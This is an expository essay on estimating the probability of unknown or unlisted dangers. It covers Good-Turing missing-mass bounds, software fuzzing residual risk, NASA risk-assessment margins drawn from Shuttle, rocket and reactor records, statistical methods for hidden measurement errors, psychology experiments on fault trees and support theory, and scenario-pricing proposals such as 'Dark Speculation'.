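| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

After a thousand trials without the event, the 0.3% bound means that a higher probability would make so long a clean run unlikely. It is not an estimate of the event's true probability, which could be zero.

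The event can be "anything not on this list", so the rule applies to dangers that nobody has named. But the engineer has to fix the list before she starts watching. If she adds each new fault to the list as she goes, she learns nothing from finding no unlisted faults in the record. Maurer's bound allows the list to grow with the record, but it is looser. If none of the last *m* reports was of a new type, the 95% bound on the missing mass is about 8.6/*m* instead of 3/*m*.

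Nobody can collect three million clean trials of a new reactor design or a new kind of physics experiment before deciding whether to go ahead. After one clean run, the trial record alone is compatible with a 95% chance of disaster on the next run. Anyone who believes the danger is one in a million must have some other reason, such as a physical theory or a long record of something similar enough.

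### A limit on every estimator

So far the errors have been additive, meaning the estimate minus the truth. For rare dangers, the ratio of the two matters more. If the true probability is one in a thousand and the estimate is one in a million, the additive error is only about a tenth of a percentage point, but the estimate is a thousand times too low. An error of that ratio is important when the possible loss is very large. If eight billion people could die, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths at a probability of one in a million and eight deaths at one in a billion.

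Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator can be reliable in this relative sense without assumptions about the source of the data. Such an estimator would need to bring the ratio of estimate to truth arbitrarily close to 1, with probability arbitrarily close to certainty, given enough observations from any source.

Their proof uses a source in which each type is half as common as the one before, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They split every type after the first into a pair, giving one member three quarters of the type's probability and the other one quarter. The statistician does not know which is which. A record can easily contain one member of a pair while missing its partner and every rarer type.

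If the pair's combined probability is one unit, all the rarer types together also add up to one unit. The missing mass is then 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 units if only the more probable type in the pair is still unseen, and 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 units if only the less probable one is. The same record can arise in both cases, so an estimator must produce the same estimate for both, although one missing mass is 7/5 of the other. More data does not remove the difficulty, because there is always a rarer pair to which the same argument applies.

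The theorem is less damaging than the paper's title may suggest. Mossel and Ohannessian show that, for records of 13, 26, 52 observations and so on, doubling each time, every estimator has some source for which it misses by more than one part in ten thousand, with probability greater than one in ten thousand. They say they did not seriously try to find the largest thresholds for which this holds. Their result rules out a perfect all-purpose method, but it does not show that estimates are usually wrong by even a factor of two.

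It also allows for methods that assume something about the source. If an analyst knows that each type is rarer than the last by a constant factor, she can estimate that factor from the common types and calculate the probabilities of the rest. Good-Turing becomes accurate in relative terms if the number of types seen exactly once grows without limit as the record grows. This often happens in language, where longer texts contain more words that appear only once. Statisticians call many such sources heavy-tailed, which here means that they contain a great many rare types, not that losses can be large.

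The estimator therefore works best where surprises are still frequent, which is awkward for safety. In a well-studied field where new types have nearly stopped appearing, the engineer may find no type that occurs only once. Good-Turing then gives a missing mass of exactly zero, which is not credible.

An analyst who can limit the number of possible types can calculate in advance how long a record she needs before she can expect little to remain unseen. If there are at most 50 types, for example, *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) shows that the expected missing mass after 1,000 observations is below about 1.8%. Without such a limit she has no guarantee, because Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any rate of decline, however slow, some source has an expected missing mass that declines more slowly. Somebody worried about unknown unknowns is unlikely to know how many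 types there are.

### Why both sides can cite the same mathematics

The incident reports support the view that analysts can reason about unnamed dangers. The engineer can estimate how often new types of fault will turn up without describing any of them, and the guarantee in terms of *n* and *e* makes no assumption about how common each type is. Reynosa's claim that unknown unknowns "cannot be calculated" is false for a factory with a long record.

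People who think statistics cannot deal with unlisted dangers can reply by citing a result from Mossel and Ohannessian. The two present it as support for a view they associate with Nassim Taleb, whose book *The Black Swan* is about rare events with large effects. On this view, nobody can learn the probability of such events from data without assuming something about the shape of the distribution.

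Both sides are right, because the guarantee limits the additive error, which is what a repair department cares about, while the impossibility theorem concerns the relative error. But the theorem helps sceptics less than they may think. Somebody who wants reassurance needs only a low enough upper bound, not an estimate that is accurate in both directions, and the bounds of 3/*n* and 8.6/*m* require no assumption about how common the types are. For catastrophic risks, the main obstacle to a low enough bound is the shortage of trials, which no theorem about estimators can make up for.

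### Where trials are cheap

Software testers can run billions of trials. Many use a fuzzer, a program that feeds automatically generated inputs to another program and checks for crashes and security flaws. Böhme reports an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that finding nothing, even after a week of fuzzing, never justifies any confidence that the program is free of flaws.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) adapted a more modest question that ecologists could already answer. An ecologist collecting insects in a rain forest wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Böhme treated each program input as an insect and the behaviour it triggers, such as the path it takes through the code, as its species. The missing mass is then the chance that the next input will make the program do something it has not yet done. If the tester has found no flaw so far, any flaw the next input reveals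 will be new, so the same calculation applies to the remaining risk.

He tested the idea in a study he calls preliminary, running a widely used fuzzer called AFL for a total of 8.2 months on six open-source programs in which flaws would threaten security. He examined the Good-Turing estimate, forecasts of how many more species would turn up if the fuzzer kept going, and an estimate of the share of all species found so far. He reports reasonably low bias and high precision, both of which improved as the inputs accumulated. An estimate from one run also represented other runs of the same length fairly well.

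The result is encouraging partly because AFL violates an assumption of the mathematics, which is that each input is drawn independently. AFL chooses new inputs based on what earlier ones did. Later evaluations, however, found that one of the estimates, the total number of program elements that a fuzzer can reach, tends to be too low, perhaps because of this adaptation. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking such estimates on artificial programs for which the right answer is known, and changing what counts as one observation to see whether the estimate moves.

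Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz presented an extension of the method at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2021). According to *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025), it quantifies the risk of stopping a test too early. Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, presented in April 2026, distinguishes the chance that the next input reveals a new bug from the chance that it reveals anything new. A tester can stop when the estimated chance of anything new falls below a chosen threshold. This is cautious, since most new behaviour is harmless.

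Software testing can set a very low upper limit on the chance of finding a flaw. Böhme imagines a client who wants that chance to be no more than one in 100 million per input. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300 million inputs that reveal no flaw. He reports that Google's testing service was generating some 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects, or roughly 200 billion for each. At that rate, 300 million independent inputs would take about two minutes.

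A low probability per trial may still not mean a low risk. An attacker who could also try 200 billion inputs a day, each with a one in 100 million chance of success, would succeed about 2,000 times a day. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee to an attacker who has no more resources than the tester and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. The estimate does not apply to someone who reads the code and constructs an input by hand, because that person is not sampling inputs as the fuzzer does.

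### What kind of record is needed

As the attacker example shows, the method needs repeated, independent draws from a source that stays the same. Ben-Hamou and colleagues point out that independence may be unrealistic even in the method's standard applications, because the words in a sentence depend on the words before them. In a factory, one power cut may produce thirty reports, so 1,000 reports may contain far fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the company replaces its pumps with a new design, the old reports describe a source that no longer exists. Reynosa made the same point about new physics experiments.

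People also have to agree on how to sort events into types. If the engineer treats any difference in wording as a new type, all 1,000 reports are unique and the estimate is 100%. If she sorts them only into "mechanical", "electrical" and "human error", every type is common and the estimate is zero. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so she has to choose categories that match the decision, such as by counting two faults as the same type if the same precaution would prevent both.

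Some events don't fall into types. Maurer asks how likely lightning is to strike more than a given distance from every previous strike. He adapts Good-Turing by counting the strikes that are isolated from all others, and shows that the estimate's typical error still shrinks as the record grows. But closeness does not sort strikes into groups, since one strike may be close to two others that are far from each other. The missing mass can therefore vary greatly between records. In Maurer's extreme example, almost all the observations are far from one another, but all lie close to one central point. The missing mass stays near one until an observation falls on that point, then drops to zero.

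A record also requires someone to survive the event and write it down. A factory can record one fire and later record another, but an event that killed everyone would never appear in a record that anyone could read. Whether the absence of such events from the record is any evidence of safety is a separate question.

Even when a record meets all these conditions, the missing mass doesn't measure how bad the next new event will be. Ben-Hamou and colleagues describe the types in their mathematics as symbols "devoid of numerical significance". Suppose two factories each have 1,000 reports and 24 types of event that occur once. In one factory, all 24 are problems like jammed doors and loose labels, while in the other, one is an explosion that killed three people. Both get an estimate of 2.4%. To calculate an expected loss, the engineer would have to multiply that estimate by the average harm from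 types of event not yet seen there. Recorded losses may be a poor guide to that average, especially if a single extreme case could outweigh all the rest.

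## How much have risk analyses missed in the past?

The builders of a new rocket or reactor lack the long record of incidents that a factory can learn from. They usually estimate its risk by probabilistic risk assessment, which means listing the ways an accident could happen, estimating the probability of each and adding them up. Some of these machines later ran for decades, and some had accidents. Engineers have compared the estimates with what happened to work out how much the lists leave out.

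### Adding up a list of accidents

Suppose a rocket's fuel valve has a 4% chance of sticking during a flight, and the backup valve has a 10% chance of failing when the crew needs it. The chance of losing the rocket this way is 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004. Analysts call such a chain of events a scenario. Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024), in *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, give the formula for combining independent scenarios that all end in the same loss:

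P(loss) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If the analyst finds two more scenarios with probabilities of 0.003 each, the total is just under 0.01. With probabilities this small, the formula gives almost the same answer as addition. Now suppose there is another scenario nobody has thought of, with a probability of 0.02. The true risk is then about 0.03, three times her figure.

Omitting a scenario can only make the total risk estimate too low, whereas a wrong probability for a listed scenario can push it in either direction. Dezfuli and colleagues conclude that an organisation relying only on the scenarios it has identified will tend to accept more risk than it intends.

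Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, compare analysing the risk of a new launch system with estimating the risk of dying in a car without accident statistics. American statistics record tens of thousands of road deaths a year, whatever the cause. Somebody without them would have to imagine every kind of accident, such as a drowsy driver running a red light as another car crosses, and would probably leave out a lot, especially if she had done little driving. Analysts also tend to work towards a target, and Youngblood and Dezfuli point out that they put less effort into modelling once the answer looks good enough, so they may have stopped early when a result is reassuring.

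### A factor learned from earlier systems

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded paper, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett propose correcting for missed risks by multiplying the calculated risk by a factor learned from earlier systems. If similar systems turned out to be five times as dangerous as their known risks implied, an analyst who calculates a risk of 1 in 100 should plan for 1 in 20. The factor covers unknown unknowns and underappreciated risks together.

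Project managers already do something like this with budgets. They hold reserves because large projects tend to overrun. The Shuttle programme, for example, cost about 4.6 times its first estimate after adjusting for inflation. NASA had no equivalent requirement for accident probabilities, and in its 2014 annual report, its safety advisory panel called for "a healthy margin" between the calculated risk and the highest acceptable risk.

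The Space Shuttle provides the most detailed evidence. Over 28 years, analysts produced very different estimates of the chance of losing the crew on one flight.

| Year | Estimated risk per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1/35 | More use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1/131 | Detailed analysis of some systems |
| 1998 | 1/234 | Similar to 1995, unpublished |
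| 2003–2010 | 1/61 to 1/90 | Full analyses after the second accident |

Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, in 1986. The chance of losing a crew within 25 flights was at most 2.5% under the 1982 estimate and about 50% under the 1983 estimate.

After Columbia became the second Shuttle to be destroyed, NASA analysts used their latest model, and everything they had learned since the earlier launches, to estimate the risk of each one. They put the risk of the first flight at about 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then removed what the two accidents had revealed, to estimate the risk a detailed analysis would have found at the time. The hindsight estimate was about five times the estimate without that information just before the Challenger flight, and about three times before the 87th flight.

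This factor of five is a ratio between two model estimates, neither of which was observed directly. The hindsight figure may also be too high. If every early flight had a 1 in 12 chance of disaster, the Shuttle had only about a 1 in 8 chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did.

Fixing faults did not steadily reduce the risk either. According to the model, the redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%, but a later change in how workers applied foam to the fuel tank raised it by about 80%, because more debris struck the spacecraft.

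### Rockets and reactors

Unmanned rockets fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured. Benjamin and colleagues looked at 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. About 28% of launches among each system's first five failed to reach orbit, compared with about 7% of all the systems' launches up to 1999. Some of the improvement came from better technology, but much came from finding and removing faults that the designers had missed or underestimated.

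To separate these effects, Benjamin and colleagues compared each rocket's early failure rate with the part they attributed to known risks. Most of the programmes had never had a probabilistic risk assessment, so the researchers had to infer that part from the failure record itself.

- The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets had an initial risk about ten times their known risk. Engineers had developed them in great haste early in the Cold War.
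- For the American Atlas, which failed ten times in its first 19 flights, the ratio was about three.
- For Delta, it was about one. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, so it had already exposed most of the hidden faults.

These ratios are rough. Benjamin and colleagues calculated the early failure rate from the launches up to the tenth failure, and they acknowledge that other methods give significantly higher or lower rates. The speed of improvement was more consistent. In each programme they examined, the total risk halved after about 40 flights, because engineers tried to remove each fault as soon as it became apparent.

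The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full analysis of its kind, estimated that an American nuclear reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate about ten times the prediction.

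Three accidents are too few to establish the factor as four, but they are evidence against the prediction, because at the predicted rate the chance of three or more in that time would have been about 4%. The comparison is also imperfect, because the study was about American reactors and two of the accidents happened elsewhere.

Benjamin and colleagues also report failure rates for other machines. Early rates were up to 12 times the later rates for certain hydro-mechanical devices, and up to six times for Army equipment such as helicopters and missiles. Dividing by two to allow for better technology, they get ratios of about six and three.

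### The recommended margins

Benjamin and colleagues used these records to draw up a guide for systems that have not yet flown or run. The guide gives a margin, which is the extra risk to add as a multiple of the calculated risk. A margin of four therefore means multiplying the calculated risk by five.

| Margin | When to use it | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same or an equivalent system has run at least 125 times and its risk has levelled off | Several rockets after 125 flights |
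| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ranks above cost, no significantly new technology | Delta |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ranks above cost and managers listen to staff | The Shuttle, if the reforms after Columbia had come earlier |
| About 4 | The same pressure and novelty, but cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety and management is hierarchical | The Shuttle as it was |
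| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule far above safety, technology well beyond experience | Molniya and Soyuz |

The entry for Delta is more conservative than the evidence behind it. The ratio of total to known risk is one, which implies a margin of zero.

NASA has since included the idea in its guidance. Dezfuli and colleagues give the example of a complex mission with a very new design, for which simulations put the chance of losing the crew at 0.01. Past experience suggests that unknown and underappreciated risks could add as much as four times that figure, for a total of about 0.05. Managers should then compare 0.05, rather than 0.01, with the risk they are willing to tolerate. If their limit were 0.02, the mission would exceed it once these risks were included.

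They tell analysts to estimate the margin for each project from historical data and expert judgement, and to look for warning signs that have accompanied past accidents, such as complexity, novelty and schedule pressure. In one example, an appendix puts the total risk at five times the known risk for a project under time pressure whose managers put safety first. The earlier guide would have put it at three times.

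### What the factor measures

The Shuttle's factor of five is weak evidence about unknown unknowns. Engineers knew before the Challenger flight that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster rockets could fail in the cold. They also knew before Columbia's last flight that foam from the fuel tank could damage the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues therefore class both accidents as underappreciated risks, and blame poorly tested models and overconfidence after earlier successes. Youngblood and Dezfuli add that both kinds of fault had appeared on earlier flights. NASA could have closed most of the gap by taking risks it had already listed more seriously.

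The reactor record is better evidence about incomplete lists. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments kept the operators from understanding what was happening, a problem the Reactor Safety Study had not included in its calculation. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. That one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years is close to the Reactor Safety Study's prediction, so the analysts may have been roughly right about the dangers they included, though a single accident is too little evidence to be sure.

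The right correction factor also depends on the quality of the analysis. Multiplying the 1982 Shuttle estimate by five gives between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000, still far below the hindsight figure of 1 in 12. Multiplying the 1983 estimate by five gives 1 in 7, which is too high. Benjamin and colleagues allow for this by restricting their guide to thorough analyses whose results fit the experience of similar systems. The restriction makes sense, but it excludes many of the cases where people most want a correction.

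The analyst must then decide which earlier systems are similar, which is the reference class problem again. Benjamin and colleagues describe the Shuttle's technology as fairly mature, with a launch vehicle based largely on the older Titan rocket. Before the first flight, someone could have used this to argue for a margin of one, like Delta's. Their guide gives the Shuttle a margin of four, in a category for systems that use new technology, combine old technologies in new ways or stretch them beyond experience. They based each category mainly on one or two vehicles whose records they had already seen, so those records can't also test the guide. Youngblood and Dezfuli are more cautious. They think the records of past programmes predict the risk of a first flight only weakly, and support little more than a warning that one or more of the first several flights may well fail.

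Multiplication also assumes that hidden risks shrink along with known ones. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that many safety measures protect against more than the danger that prompted them. After the loss of Columbia, NASA began to inspect each Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. But they accept that a narrow repair does not reduce hidden risks. Suppose a rocket has a known risk of 0.01 and a hidden risk of 0.04, and engineers halve the known risk with repairs that leave the hidden risk unchanged. The true total falls from 0.05 to 0.045, but multiplying the new known risk by five gives 0.025.

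The method has least to offer for experiments that might destroy the Earth, because analysts can estimate a factor only from failures that people survive and count. The calculation also needs a known risk to start from. If physicists have ruled out every danger on their list, the known risk is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The failure rates of other new machines are a poor substitute, because how often rockets fail to reach orbit is almost no evidence of how often a collider would produce something that consumes the planet.

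### Learning from disagreement

NASA's method needs data on past failures, but scientists can sometimes infer unknown errors from conflicting measurements. If separate measurements of the same quantity disagree by more than their stated errors allow, at least one probably contains an error that nobody has found. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) compares two statistical methods that use such disagreements to widen the error bars.

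William Press's 1996 method treats each measurement as either sound or worthless. The analyst does not know which are sound, so she considers every combination, of which there are eight for three measurements. For each combination, she uses only the sound measurements, or her prior beliefs if there are none. She then averages the results, giving more weight to combinations that fit the data better. She also estimates how often measurements of this kind are sound, so a conflict between two of them reduces her confidence in the rest.

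Bernal and Peacock's 2018 method assumes that every measurement contains some information but may be off by an unknown amount, and that its stated error may also be wrong. If the measurements conflict, the method estimates that these mistakes are large.

Hatfield tried both methods on a prediction of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. The theory predicts that two particles of light can collide and produce an electron and its antiparticle. One set of results put the rate about 26% below the prediction, another about 20% above it, and a third about 11% below. The third had by far the smallest stated error, so it largely determines the result of an ordinary calculation, which gives a 90% chance that the true rate is between 0.89 and 0.98 times the prediction. Taken literally, this suggests that the theory is wrong. Press's method widens the range to between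 0.23 and 4.8 times the prediction, and Bernal and Peacock's gives 0.44 to 2.5. The predicted rate is well within both ranges.

Hatfield also applied the methods to the mass of invisible matter around galaxies and to the size of laser needed for nuclear fusion. He reports that the uncertainty around the central estimate usually about doubled, although it grew at least tenfold in the light example. The probability of extreme values rose by many orders of magnitude. The two methods' estimates of those probabilities usually differed by a factor of about ten, which he finds comforting given how hard it is to estimate anything so unlikely.

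A correction factor of five or ten may therefore be far too small for a claim that something is extremely improbable. NASA's factors come from machines that failed in a few per cent of flights or more, which leaves little room for a larger correction. Particle physicists often want a result that chance alone would produce less than once in a million times. Hatfield notes that many such results have still turned out to be wrong. In one case, particles seemed to travel faster than light because of a problem with a fibre-optic cable. Such unnoticed faults are much more common than one in a million, so they largely determine how much to trust the result.

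It is hard to tell whether the wider error bars are the right width. Hatfield simulated 100 cases, replacing one of four measurements with a random value in each. Press's method came close to the truth in 90% of them, compared with 41% for Bernal and Peacock's and 40% for the ordinary calculation. But the test favoured Press's method, which assumes that a bad measurement is worthless in the way these random values were.

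The methods did worse in the fusion example. Physicists had expected a laser of about one megajoule to be enough for ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. The National Ignition Facility in California built one of about two megajoules, and for years it fell short. Hatfield supposed, for illustration, that a new estimate of the requirement was 10 megajoules, give or take one. The ordinary 90% range was 9 to 12 megajoules. Press's method widened it to 7 to 33, and Bernal and Peacock's to 4 to 73. In December 2022, the laboratory announced that its existing laser had achieved ignition with about two megajoules, which is below all three ranges. This shows that a much wider range can still miss, though it is not a fair test of either method because the starting estimate was invented.

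Both methods also depend on measurements that fail independently. If the measurements all share the same hidden error, they will agree, and their agreement will look like evidence that nothing is wrong. With a single safety argument, there is no second estimate to compare it with. Hatfield regards the methods as imperfect models, useful for estimating the probability of an extreme result to within about a factor of ten.

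He also tried both methods during the COVID-19 pandemic. At the end of October 2020, British officials presented four models' forecasts of daily deaths in the winter wave if the government took no further action. Three put the peak at about 2,000 deaths a day and the fourth at about 4,000. Both methods gave some probability to a peak higher than any in the four forecasts. A faster-spreading variant, which none of the models had allowed for, appeared within weeks. But England had already gone into lockdown, so the forecasts can't be checked against the actual peak of about 1,400 deaths a day.

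## Can people tell what is missing from a list of dangers?

An analyst with no record of similar failures may have to ask experts how much her list leaves out. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgement with a problem familiar to most drivers, a car that won't start.

### The missing branches

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to imagine 100 cases of a car failing to start. People said how many cases belonged under each branch of a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. The full tree had seven branches: battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Some people saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three branches removed.

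If the ignition branch is missing, cars with faulty ignitions still fail to start, so those cases belong under "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree put about 8 of the 100 cases there. Students who saw a shorter tree should have put far more there, but they added only a fraction of the cases from the missing branches.

| Branches removed | Cases that belonged under "all other problems" | Cases people put there |
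|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47 | 14 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61 | 23 |

The researchers calculated the middle column from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from garage records. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups' answers conflict, but not which group was closer to the truth. Seeing "vandalism" on the full tree may have led people to attribute too many cases to it.

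Garage mechanics did better than the students, but when they saw a shorter tree, their figure for "all other problems" was still about half what it should have been. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate but still did not allow fully for the missing branches.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may not think of the missing causes, they may think of them but file them under one of the remaining branches, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's source seemed, and separately asked people to come up with causes and to sort causes into branches. They concluded that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that unclear categories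 can add to the problem.

Fox and Clemen (2005) suggest another explanation in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*: a typical judge first gives every listed event the same probability and then adjusts too little. With three named branches and "all other problems", she would start with 25 cases for each. This may partly explain the students' averages, but it can't explain them by itself. Someone who starts at 25 and moves too little towards 47 or 61 should still end up above 25, and both groups' averages were below 25.

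The causes left off the list were familiar ones, such as flat batteries, so the students could have named them if they had thought harder. Nobody can run the same test with a cause that even the experimenter doesn't know. The results therefore give an analyst a reason to distrust her feeling that a list is nearly complete, but she can't use them to work out how much to add for dangers nobody knows about.

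### Why detail makes a danger seem likelier

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a general explanation of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

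Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If *A* and *B* are the only two alternatives, the judged probability of *A* is

P(*A*, *B*) = s(*A*) / [s(*A*) + s(*B*)],

where s stands for support. Suppose "an accident at the laboratory" has a support of 2 and "no accident" has a support of 8. The judged probability of an accident is 2/10, or 20%. Now someone rewrites the first description as "a fire, a leak, an explosion or any other accident". It covers exactly the same events, but the examples remind people of things that might happen, and its support rises to 4. The judged probability is now 4/12, or 33%. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. Unpacking "no accident" instead would lower the judged probability of an accident.

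In one study, students judged the likely cause of death of a randomly chosen American. Those who judged natural causes as a whole gave them an average probability of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. This gap is smaller when people judge frequencies, such as cases out of 100, rather than probabilities. The students who looked at the car diagram judged frequencies, so a risk analyst who asks for probabilities may get worse answers than those students gave.

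Support theory predicts that people reading a list of dangers will give too little probability to whatever it leaves out, because "something else" brings few examples to mind. It also predicts that they may give too much to a danger described at length. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found related errors when they asked people to estimate how often various things kill. People overestimated rare causes, underestimated common ones, and exaggerated some causes compared with others that were equally frequent. The researchers traced this partly to how much people had heard about each cause and how memorable it was.

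The two errors push the estimate of total risk in opposite directions, but we can't assume that they cancel. A critic of the collider who describes a black hole destroying the Earth may lead people to overestimate this danger while they still give too little thought to dangers nobody has described.

An analyst can't fix the catch-all just by asking about it in more detail. If she rewrites "any other cause" as "a design error, a tired operator, an unfamiliar material or any other cause", she will probably get a higher estimate without having learned anything new about the machine.

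### Writing disasters down and pricing them

If people underrate dangers they haven't imagined, an organisation could pay someone to imagine more of them. US law already requires something like this of insurers that cover terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate what they would pay for property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical expenses after a kind of attack that had never happened. In the scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137 exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and a light wind carried the caesium about ten kilometres to the north-east.

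In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose making such exercises routine for the most advanced AI systems, whose possible harms they think nobody can fully list. They sort events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined, which "God alone knows". Their process works in rounds and aims to help people imagine events in the last group before they happen.

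1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, saying who does what and in what order.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for real events that have happened in the meantime.
4. The agency adds up the expected losses from observed and imagined events, publishes the story and the new total, and starts again.

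The agency could get its stories from war games or from experts who play attackers. Carpenter and colleagues also mention a novel about a future war, which cybersecurity specialists recommended to them, and they expect AI systems to help write the stories. They warn against repeating one kind of exercise too often, because people who approach a problem in different ways notice different things.

The total in the last step is called the process-knowable risk estimate. Suppose a familiar kind of accident happens once in ten years and costs $1 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. The agency then writes about an attack that nobody has seen, and the underwriters judge that it would happen once in 500 years and cost $100 billion, which adds $200 million a year. The estimate is $300 million a year.

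Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who does no organised speculation. She sees everything that has happened, but notices each imagined danger only with some probability π. They prove that, on average, her estimate differs from the agency's by

(π − 1) × frequency × average loss,

summed over the imagined dangers. If π is one quarter, the difference is −0.75 × $200 million, so she comes out $150 million a year too low by the agency's standard. They also prove that her estimate shows too little spread in the possible losses. If she gets better at noticing dangers on her own, speculation helps most in the early rounds, and it helps more if she starts out noticing little and improves slowly.

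### What the proofs assume

These results follow almost directly from the design of the comparison. It measures the analyst's shortfall against the agency's estimate, not the true risk, and Carpenter and colleagues assume that she can't estimate the imagined losses better than the agency does. If the underwriters had judged the attack to be a once-in-50-years event, her shortfall would have been ten times as large, whether or not they were right. Events that nobody has imagined don't affect the comparison because both the analyst and the agency miss them.

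Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss figures but assume that they average out to zero. That assumption is hard to accept for frequencies, because support theory gives a reason to expect errors in one direction. The proposal calls for detailed stories, and detail tends to make a story seem more probable.

Their main safeguard is to keep the writers and underwriters apart, so that a sceptical underwriter can give a frightening story a very low frequency. They show that this can improve the estimate if the underwriters' frequency errors shrink as the imagined disaster gets larger. It isn't clear why the errors would shrink, since underwriters have the least experience with the largest disasters. Separation also doesn't stop an underwriter from being swayed by the story she reads. Carpenter and colleagues consider the case where underwriters are as anxious as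 the writers. One inflated story could then push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology, especially in the early rounds. In that case, an analyst who had never thought of the story would have made the better decision.

The Atlanta exercise avoids much of this difficulty because it was mainly about what the bomb would cost. Insurers have a basis for estimating that because they know what buildings are worth and what medical care costs. The proposed process also requires an estimate of how often the attack would happen, and there is no record of dirty bombs from which to work that out. Crease would call that estimate a fictive probability, even if it came from an underwriter.

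It is also unclear which event the underwriters should price. The chance of a bomb at that corner at that hour is close to zero, but a bomb at the next corner would do nearly the same damage. If the underwriters price only the exact story, the agency would need a huge number of stories to cover the danger. If they price all similar attacks, two stories may include some of the same attacks, and adding their prices would count those attacks twice. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that the categories must not overlap, but someone has to define their boundaries before the sum can be meaningful.

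A scenario can be useful even if nobody trusts its price. Carpenter and colleagues ask for stories with at least one step where someone could have prevented the loss by acting differently. In the Atlanta story, one such step is the theft or purchase of the caesium. Officials who read it might decide to guard caesium more closely, which could be worth doing across a wide range of probabilities. Prompting such precautions seems a better reason to fund the exercise than the estimate it produces. Carpenter and colleagues have not tested the process, and they say the best way to find out whether it is worthless is to try it.

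### Searching the blanks in a table

Writers tend to return to the dangers they find interesting. In *Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (2023), Sinclair-Desgagné proposes a more mechanical search. The analyst makes a table with known objects as rows and known attributes as columns, and marks which objects have which attributes. For the blank cells, she then asks whether the object might have the attribute even though she has no reason to think it does.

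If the doctors in Panama who stood hospital beds in bowls of water had made such a table, it might have had a row for the bowls and a column for "helps to spread yellow fever", with a blank where they met. Sinclair-Desgagné proves that any newly discovered link between an object and an attribute that are both already in the table must fall in one of the blanks. This is close to true by definition, but it helps the analyst decide where to look. He also groups the blanks, for example by putting together objects that lack the same attributes, so that the analyst can examine related possibilities together.

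An analyst can't use the method to find an object or attribute that is missing from the table. The method also takes a lot of work. A table with 40 rows and 40 columns has 1,600 cells, so if 300 are marked, she still has 1,300 to check, most of them meaningless, before she considers combinations. Sinclair-Desgagné writes that it "remains to be seen" whether the scheme will be fruitful in practice.

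### When is the list long enough?

An analyst can check every blank in her table and still not know how much of the world the table leaves out. The stopping rule in *Dark Speculation* doesn't measure this either. Carpenter and colleagues advise continuing as long as another round is worth more than it costs, counting both the better estimate and the chance to prevent a disaster, and they accept that this might mean never stopping. An agency that stops under this rule has learned that the next story isn't worth its cost, which could be true while many dangers remain unimagined.

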